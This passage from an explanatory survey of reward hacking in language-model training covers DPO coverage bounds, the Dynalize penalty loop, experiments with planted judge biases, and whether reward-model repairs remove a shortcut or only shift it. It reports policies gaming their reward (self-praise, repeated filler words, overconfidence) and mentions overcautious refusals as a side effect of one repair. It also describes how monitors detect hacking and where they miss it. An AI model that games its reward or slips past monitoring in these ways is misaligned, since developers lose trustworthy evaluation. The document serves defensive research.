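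For ordinary methods, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. A *single-policy* guarantee is much better, because it depends only on how well the data cover the policy the developer wants to match. If some good policy stays close to the data, the trained policy will do nearly as well, even if the data cover many other policies poorly.

Huang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on people's choices. Their variant adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's implicit KL penalty. With $N$ comparisons, its shortfall in average true reward $J$ against any chosen policy $\pi^\star$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

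$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ bounds the gaps between the scores a policy can imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A policy with 100 times the coverage coefficient needs 100 times as much data for the same shortfall. If $R$ is 5, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for showing how data needs grow than for calculating them.

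An example from the same paper shows how the penalty helps. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are a standard answer worth 0.5, and most of the rest are worth 0. Two rare replies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear once in 20,000 draws. With 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that the data contain neither rare reply. The fitted reward could then easily score the one worth 0 above the one worth 1.

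If that happens, a policy trained with a KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.01 gives the worthless rare reply practically every time. With the combined penalty at the same coefficient, the policy gives it only about 0.2% of the time and almost always gives the standard answer. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 would also help, reducing the worthless reply to about 1.5%, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no KL coefficient works well.

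The combined penalty keeps the policy from relying on either rare reply, without showing which one is bad. So if the fitted reward happened to be right, the policy would miss a reply worth twice as much as the standard answer.

This method assumes that the responses in the preference data came from the reference policy. But developers often use data written by other models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities they cannot see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the data into separate parts, train a policy on each, and combine the policies so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonable probability.

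On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat its starting version 76.1% of the time when trained this way and 70.7% of the time when trained with Huang and colleagues' method. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse, while the new method levelled off.

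The proof is far from covering these experiments. It applies only when developers can treat every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the required data grow with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses. For a single prompt with ten possible responses, the theorem requires 27 policies to reach 95% confidence, but the best results in the experiments came from two or three policies. The experiments also combined the policies one token at a time, an approximation the proof does not cover. Barla and colleagues call extending the guarantee to general policies the most important open question.

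Both coverage guarantees define the true reward as whatever explains people's choices, so they protect against errors from limited data but not against a shortcut that also fools the annotators.

### Estimating the correlation

To use the correlation bound, developers need a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues suggest getting trusted scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses, calculating their correlation with the proxy, and using the lower end of a confidence interval as $r$. They haven't tested this procedure.

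If 100 responses give a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain from best-of-4 sampling falls from 0.54 to about 0.4, and no gain is guaranteed at $n=16$. With 1,000 responses, the interval narrows to between 0.78 and 0.82.

For best-of-n sampling, developers should measure the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality scores among responses to the same prompt. A reward model might give high scores to easy prompts and low scores to hard ones, which would produce a high overall correlation even if its scores did not distinguish good answers to a prompt from bad ones. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores avoids this.

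A more serious problem is that the interval assumes the sample is representative. For example, once in 100,000 draws, the reference policy might give a response 1,000 standard deviations worse than average, such as a command that deletes a user's files. Such responses could lower the true correlation from 0.8 to about 0.2. A sample of 1,000 would miss them 99% of the time, so the estimate would still be about 0.8 and the bound would be wrong in the case where it matters most.

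Milder exploits are easier to deal with. If the rare response is only 5 standard deviations worse than average, it hardly changes the correlation, so the estimate remains accurate and the bound still holds. Best-of-4 sampling can make any response at most four times as common, and a mild exploit that is still rare after that increase does little damage.

### Responses outside the reference policy's range

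These guarantees all depend on what the reference policy already does. If the reference policy often gives a certain kind of response, developers can measure the reward model's error on it and let the trained policy use it more. If the reference policy rarely gives that kind of response, the guarantee works by keeping it rare, so it doesn't cover a trained policy that relies heavily on it.

The bounds apply only if the reference policy assigns some probability to every response the trained policy gives. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so this assumption usually holds technically. But a string of complex code like the one that overwhelmed the Gaia2 verifier could be so unlikely under the reference policy that no sample would contain it. If the trained policy used that string regularly, the ratio of its probability under the two policies would be enormous,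 and the bounds would give no useful guarantee.

Developers could widen the range by measuring the correlation on a mixture of ordinary responses and responses found by red-teaming. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee an improvement over the mixture, which is a lower standard because the mixture includes the attacks. It would also cover only the kinds of exploit that the attackers found. For newer kinds, developers need to label what the policy produces during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that optimizing a reward repaired with such feedback produces a policy no worse than the reference policy.

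## Finding and penalizing shortcuts while the policy trains

Limiting how far the policy can move keeps unfamiliar responses rare, but it doesn't show whether a new kind of response is good or bad. Developers can instead look for shortcuts as they emerge during training and penalize each one before it spreads. They don't have to predict a shortcut, but they have to notice it in time and correctly identify it as a shortcut.

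The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, along with their proxy rewards.
2. Look for features that are common in highly rewarded responses but make a response worse.
3. For each such feature, write a test that a judge can apply to a single response.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that shows the feature.
5. Drop the test once responses stop showing the feature, and return to the first step.

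### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this loop in a method called Dynalize. The reward model stays fixed, and a response loses a set amount of reward for each penalty it triggers:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_\theta(x,y)-\lambda\,\big(h_1(x,y)+\dots+h_m(x,y)\big).$$

$R_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $m$ is the number of penalties currently on the list. The verdict $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response and 0 if not. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, so a response with three penalized behaviours loses 1.5 points. A behaviour still raises the total reward if the reward model adds more than 0.5 for it.

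Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees which ones scored above average for their prompt, because training reinforces those. It can propose a penalty for a behaviour only if it finds that behaviour in responses to at least two prompts. Another check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties, and at most one new penalty is added to the list each time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every training response against the whole list in a single pass. A penalty is removed from the list when no response in a step triggers it. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it.

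These settings determine how common a habit must be before the loop can detect it. The table gives the chance that a habit appears for at least two prompts in a sample of 32, assuming it appears independently in each response.

| Share of responses with the habit | Chance that one sample shows it for two prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% |

A single sample would usually miss a habit that appears in 1% of responses, but sampling repeats every five steps, so a later sample could catch the habit if it becomes more common.

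Catching a habit very late is also a problem. Dynalize trains the policy with a variant of GRPO, so only differences in reward within a group of 16 responses to the same prompt matter. If all 16 have the habit, they all lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect. When 60% of responses have the habit, this almost never happens. At 99%, it happens for about 85% of prompts.

### Results on two tasks

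Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks without checkable answers, using a policy with 35 billion parameters. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient, and the reward model reflects the preferences of clinical psychologists. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model is based on people's choices between stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step.

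Two external benchmarks stood in for the true reward. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
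| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the policy trained against the reward model alone, its benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. On both tasks, Dynalize's final policy beat the best version from that run, so stopping the run early would not have closed the gap. Dynalize's benchmark scores also ended below their peaks, though some of that drop may be noise, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than the last one.

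GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so its ratings might have been biased towards a policy trained with those penalties. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings, and by 0.46 and 0.64 in the others'. The lead is therefore not specific to GLM 5.2's ratings, but all three models could share a bias that clinicians would not.

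### How far one habit can spread

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added. This was probably the penalty on conversational filler, which was added at step 47 and gives "Okay, so" as an example. In creative writing, almost every story by the unpenalized policy eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

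Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model does not score that reasoning. In creative writing, the share of reasoning that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues point out that many of these behaviours are harmless on their own. Opening a reply with "Okay", for example, is a problem only when most replies do it. A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect this repetition, so they also tried training on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model was then given the policy's earlier replies too, but training with that reward model alone still led to reward hacking, while scores stayed high with Dynalize.

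Dynalize found 20 behaviours to penalize in counselling. At the end of training, the unpenalized policy's replies showed more than four of these behaviours on average, and the Dynalize policy's replies showed fewer than two. The largest difference on MindEval was for natural, unformulaic communication, where the Dynalize policy scored 3.66 and the unpenalized policy scored 2.52. When one patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the unpenalized policy wrote several paragraphs with bold text and a list of exercises, while the Dynalize policy asked what the patient had done, said or felt.

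However, some of the penalized behaviours can be useful, such as qualifying an observation, explaining why a technique works, and reassuring a patient that an exercise will not be a burden. GLM 5.2 is instructed to be conservative, but no person has to approve a penalty before it takes effect. If a penalty wrongly targets good replies, they become rarer, and once they disappear the penalty is dropped from the list, just as it would be after eliminating a real exploit.

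The loop also adds computation throughout training, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. At 512 responses per step, the judge makes about 100,000 checks in a 200-step run.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered shortcuts

After a completed run, developers have a list of exploited behaviours and many examples of each. They could use these to retrain the reward model, so that future policies might not need penalties. Baldo and colleagues tested this on the counselling task.

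Each new training pair contained two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter according to the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. A new reward model was then trained on about 15,000 of these pairs plus the original 30,000 or so.

The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy was trained on the new model alone, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while its score from the reward model kept rising. Dynalize again did better than training on the reward model alone.

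The way they built the pairs may explain part of the failure. The rejected response had to show a penalized behaviour, but the original reward model did not have to overrate it. Training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly changes it little. The preferred responses also had to score well under the flawed model, so the new data may have preserved some of its other preferences. In Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training, by contrast, the target model had scored every attack above average, and the training delayed reward hacking.

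With the new reward model, Dynalize found 15 behaviours, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20, but at least six closely match earlier entries. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same title, and restating the patient's words before asking a question appears on both under slightly different titles. Others are new, such as asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. The new policy also sometimes closed a conversation with a single word such as "Night", which is nearly the opposite of the original policy's padded replies. The retrained reward model therefore seems to have kept some of its old weaknesses while the policy found new ones.

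The effect of retraining on the list is harder to determine because nobody repeated the original run to measure how much the list varies by chance. The multi-turn experiment used the original reward model and produced 13 penalties, only some of which matched the first list. Some of the differences after retraining could therefore come from random variation in training. Still, one round of targeted data clearly did not prevent reward hacking, and the accuracy test did not reveal this failure.

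### When a policy discovers a shortcut

Real judges have many overlapping flaws, so it is difficult to say when a policy starts to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the flaw themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the score of an ordinary language-model judge:

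$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. The policy trains on the biased score, and the researchers track the clean score separately.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task, they planted one of four features: particular words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise, or a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

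| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular phrases | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
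| Instructions | Warm tone | – | Not seen |
| Health questions | Fixed format | – | Not seen |

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a response that does the task well by the odds of finding it in one that does not, so a ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in good responses. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of poor responses contain self-praise, only about 5.6% of good ones do. Early training makes good responses more common, which works against self-praise even though self-praise earns a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that this is why policies take longer to discover features with low ratios. The runs did not start hacking exactly in order of their ratios, and there were only six, but both self-praise runs started far later than the runs with ratios near 1.

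The researchers suspect that the policy did not find the last two flaws because the features are rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have revealed those flaws.

Larger flaws also show up sooner. When the bonus rewarded particular phrases in health answers, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0. When it rewarded the fixed format, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 only moved the start from step 316 to step 262.

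Most of the features spread quickly once discovered. With the standard bonus, the share of high-scoring health answers containing the rewarded phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. The policy got it right only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### What a short trial run can miss

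If a developer had tried each of these eight judges in a 100-step trial, hacking would have begun in only two of the trials. Even 200-step trials, the length of the Dynalize runs, would have revealed only three of the flaws. Step counts don't carry over directly to other models or training settings, but a trial without hacking shows only that the policy has not found a flaw yet.

Flaws that appear late can also be the most harmful. Self-praise was the last feature the policy discovered on each task, and it did the most damage on that task's benchmark. Training with the clean judge raised the policy's score on health questions from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

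Short trials can still help developers compare judges, because a judge that a policy exploits within 100 steps is unsuitable. To learn whether the policy will exploit a judge during the full run, developers need a trial that uses the same policy and lasts at least as long as that run. They can also calculate odds ratios from early responses to see which flaws might appear late in training, but only for features they already suspect.

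A defense also has to detect when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs but has no access to the clean scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it started. Over the six runs with hacking, the better of two versions misjudged the starting point by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them access to the proxy reward did not help.

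These results suggest giving Dynalize's proposer some responses from earlier in training, since it currently sees only the latest ones. But the agent analysed complete logs after training, and every log it was tested on contained hacking. The tests therefore don't show how soon it would detect hacking during a run or how often it would raise a false alarm.

### What theory promises when people label the policy's responses

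In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple, idealized version of the loop in which people judge the policy's own responses and developers keep refitting the reward model. In each round, a person chooses between one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The developers then refit the reward model to all the choices so far and switch to the policy that is optimal for the new model under a KL penalty.

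Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy added up over all rounds, with the KL penalty counted as a cost. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret after $T$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$e^{1/\beta}\;d\;\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $d$ measures how varied those functions are. Because the total grows only with the logarithm of $T$, the average gap per round shrinks toward zero.

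The procedure tends to correct itself, because if the reward model overrates a kind of response, the policy produces it more often, people see it and reject it, and the next reward model scores it lower. Earlier methods with similar guarantees deliberately favoured responses whose quality was uncertain. Wu and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary, because the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference policy. A response the reward model underrates can therefore still appear and get a label.

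The same factor makes the bound very loose for typical penalties. The factor is 2.7 for $\beta=1$, about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$, and more than $10^{43}$ for $\beta=0.01$. The simulations that support the theorem used $\beta=1$ and only six possible responses. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right.

### How many distinct exploits can appear

The quantity $d$ is the *eluder dimension*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define a version of it as the length of the longest possible sequence of surprises. Let $f^\star$ be the true reward. Response $y_i$ is a surprise if some candidate reward function $f_i$ fits all the earlier responses well but is wrong about this one by more than $\varepsilon$:

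$$\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(y_j)-f^\star(y_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\quad\text{and}\quad|f_i(y_i)-f^\star(y_i)|>\varepsilon.$$

A new exploit can appear after developers have labelled all the previous ones. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) proves a limit on how often this can happen in a related learning procedure. The number of rounds in which the learned reward exceeds the true reward by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the eluder dimension times a factor that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under this bound, small exploits can recur more often than large ones.

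*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the eluder dimension is roughly the number of features. Suppose the only features are accuracy, length and the number of lists. Exact scores for three suitably different responses determine all three weights, and therefore the score of any other response. Correcting the score of one padded answer also helps correct the scores of other padded answers. An earlier regret bound for online preference learning, in *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), also depends on the eluder dimension rather than the number of possible situations and actions.

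Without such structure, the limit can be useless. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), which introduced the eluder dimension, gives an example in which the reward is 1 at a single unknown point between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. No algorithm can be expected to find that point, because each wrong guess rules out only itself. Similarly, if a reward model could be wrong about every response independently, labelling one exploit would reveal nothing about the next, and there could be as many exploits as responses.

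Neural networks can come close to this case. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the number of inputs even for a single ReLU, a standard network unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Such a unit can be zero for almost all responses and positive only in a small region, so labels from outside that region do not show the unit's output inside it. The theorems therefore give no practical limit on the number of exploits for a neural reward model, which fits with the new exploits that appeared after Baldo and colleagues' retraining.

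This is a worst case, and real reward models may have far fewer exploits. Dynalize found 20 behaviours in one run and 15 in another, but it adds at most one penalty every five steps, so it could not have found more than about 40 in 200 steps.

### When the labels are wrong

These guarantees assume that labels are correct apart from random noise. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow systematic errors. In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ labellers compare the policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. Each labeller's probability of preferring the policy's behaviour can differ from the ideal probability, but the differences may add up to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that the best achievable regret in the worst case is about

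$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and four labellers, each off by 1 percentage point on average, so $\omega=100$. The first term is 50 and the second is 100. With 100 labellers, the first term falls to 10, but the second is still 100, because adding labellers, like adding members to an ensemble, does not remove an error they share.

Treating the labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard method that pools the labels has regret of about $\omega\sqrt{K}$, which in their example is 10,000, the maximum possible. Their method avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons the reward model is uncertain about.

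The limit $\omega$ has to hold whatever the policy does, but a shortcut that fools every labeller breaks it. As the policy comes to rely on the shortcut, the labellers are wrong round after round, and $\omega$ grows in proportion to the length of training. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee that average regret shrinks toward zero.

Dynalize faces the same risk if its language models share a blind spot with the reward model. A shortcut in that blind spot would earn a high score and trigger no penalty, so a log of penalties would not reveal it. Developers would have a better chance of finding it if people regularly read high-scoring responses that triggered no penalties.

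## Testing whether a repair removed the shortcut or moved it

When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the behaviours that a policy had exploited, the next policy found new ones. One possible reason is what Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one shortcut can lead training to push the policy toward another that is correlated with it. Developers who check only the repaired feature will see an improvement whether the policy has stopped using shortcuts or switched to a different one.

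### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Training makes whole responses more or less likely, so a policy can't adjust the features of its responses one at a time. Suppose confident answers tend to be short. If a reward model gives higher scores to both longer and more confident answers, the reward for length limits how confident the policy's answers become, and removing it lets their confidence rise.

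A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the proxy reward be an answer's length plus its expressed confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. If the two features are normally distributed, training to the optimum under a KL penalty moves their averages without changing their spread:

$$\text{shift in the averages}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,w.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the reference policy, $w$ is the list of weights in the proxy reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between confidence and length, confidence shifts by its own weight plus $\rho$ times the weight on length. The table shows what happens when developers cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.

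| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in length, before repair | Shift in length, after repair | Shift in confidence, before repair | Shift in confidence, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The repair doubles the shift in confidence when the correlation is −0.5 and reduces it when the correlation is +0.5, because in the second case the policy no longer gains confidence as a by-product of length. The reward model's weight on confidence is 1 throughout, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal either change. Penalizing length with a weight of −1 would raise the shift in confidence to 1.5 when the correlation is −0.5.

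That row is realistic, because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score it lower. Fein and colleagues began some answers with an admission of uncertainty and left others direct. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than uncertain wrong answers. When the correct answer was the uncertain one, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

### Five possible outcomes

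Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any shortcut other than the targeted one became more or less common.

| Outcome | True reward | Other shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
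| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

These definitions count a change in either direction, so the last row of the earlier table would be a side effect or a substitution even though the repair made the policy less overconfident. Developers therefore need to name the outcome and report whether each shortcut grew or shrank.

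### Why tests on fixed responses cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish the first four outcomes, even if developers know the true reward of every response in it. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, correlation with the true reward, and any combination of them.

The proof constructs cases that look identical in the audit but turn out differently after training. Add a third feature, quality, to the example. The true reward is quality alone, the proxy adds all three features with a weight of 1, and the repair removes length. In the audit data, the features are uncorrelated. Only the reference policy differs between the cases:

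| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated where they are correlated at all. Reversing the sign makes confidence rise instead of fall, and the argument still works.)

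In the overcorrection case, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had indirectly raised quality. The repair removes that benefit, even though length has no value in itself. The same repaired reward model can therefore help one policy and harm another, and no leaderboard score for the reward model alone could predict which.

The proof requires the audit responses to differ from the reference policy's. If developers audit the reference policy's responses and know $\beta$, they can weight each response by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy would do under both the original and the repaired reward, without training anything. But a response missing from the sample gets no weight, so the estimate fails if training favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

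A companion theorem shows that measuring the average true reward and the average of each listed shortcut in the responses of both trained policies is enough to tell whether a repair removed the shortcut or moved it. Those averages define the outcomes, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. The test assumes that developers can measure the true reward, and it covers only the shortcuts on their list.

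*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But some reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality, and a tiny average error can still allow a large loss. Accuracy can help developers discard a poor reward model, but it is too coarse to show whether a repair worked.

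### Why the scale of the reward matters

Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. A repair usually changes the scale because it removes part of what made the scores vary.

In the two-feature example with a correlation of +0.5, the repair reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.73 to 1. Without rescaling, the shift in confidence falls from 1.5 to 1. If developers first rescale the repaired scores to their original standard deviation, the shift rises to 1.73. The repair can therefore appear to reduce or increase overconfidence depending on whether the scores are rescaled, even though rescaling does not change their ranking. Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically, so developers may not notice that they have made this choice.

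### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps per run. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
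|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended facts) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But on open-ended questions, the policy trained with a penalty of 8 gave far fewer correct answers and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Neither change appeared in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both. Developers who had checked only length and MMLU would have judged the repair a success.

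It is less clear that the policy had switched to exploiting confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the answers directly, with overconfidence as a smaller side effect. Lamparth and colleagues expect that the reward model favoured confident wording in these runs, since other studies have found this preference, but they did not test this. They also did not check whether the policy declined to answer more often.

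With the strongest penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 percentage points on either side, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between runs. With the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

Other repairs have had different side effects. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) retested a length penalty with PPO on three language models. Quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which the paper illustrates with examples but doesn't measure against an unpenalized policy. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), researchers reweighted preference data to make a reward model less biased. Its accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by 44 points because they had given less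 weight to examples in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

### Re-testing published repairs

Two published methods for reducing length bias work on a finished reward model without retraining it. The method of Fein and colleagues finds a direction for length in the reward model's internal summary $h$ of a response. They average the summaries of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and rescale the difference to a vector $p$ of length 1. The repaired model then computes its score from

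$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

which removes everything along that direction. BIASREDUCER's edit is similar, but it adjusts how much to remove.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems with correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older reward model preferred the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had overcorrected. They penalized padding and more often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. The linear method narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the short answers. It also reduced biases against uncertainty and towards particular answer positions, but it did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences between different language models' styles.

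The other method, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a curve of score against length, then subtracts from each response's score the curve's value at that response's length.

Lamparth and colleagues applied both methods to five reward models. They then used each repaired model to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses that a small Llama model generated for each prompt. The next table covers 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval. The correlations are between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The win rates compare the repaired model's selections with the original model's, using a judge that adjusts for length. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

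| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, linear method | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, linear method | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
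| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

When responses to all prompts are pooled, calibration reduces the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning choose between responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones, but on school maths problems the calibrated models favoured longer answers. The AllenAI model's choices were correct 71.5% of the time before calibration and 67.9% after.

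The linear method did better overall, but with the AllenAI model, the choices got worse even though the correlation with length almost disappeared. Nobody measured other features of the chosen answers, so the method could have replaced length with another shortcut or overcorrected for length.

These re-tests don't compare the methods neutrally. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and they used calibration at its default strength, although its developers had left tuning to the user. In calibration's own paper, policies trained on calibrated rewards had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher. The re-tests still show that a repair can succeed with one reward model and fail with another, and that the correlation a developer chooses to check can lead to the wrong conclusion.

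Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on reducing reward-model bias. None reported enough to establish a success without side effects. They sorted the works into three groups:

- Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, including the two re-tested methods.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other shortcuts.
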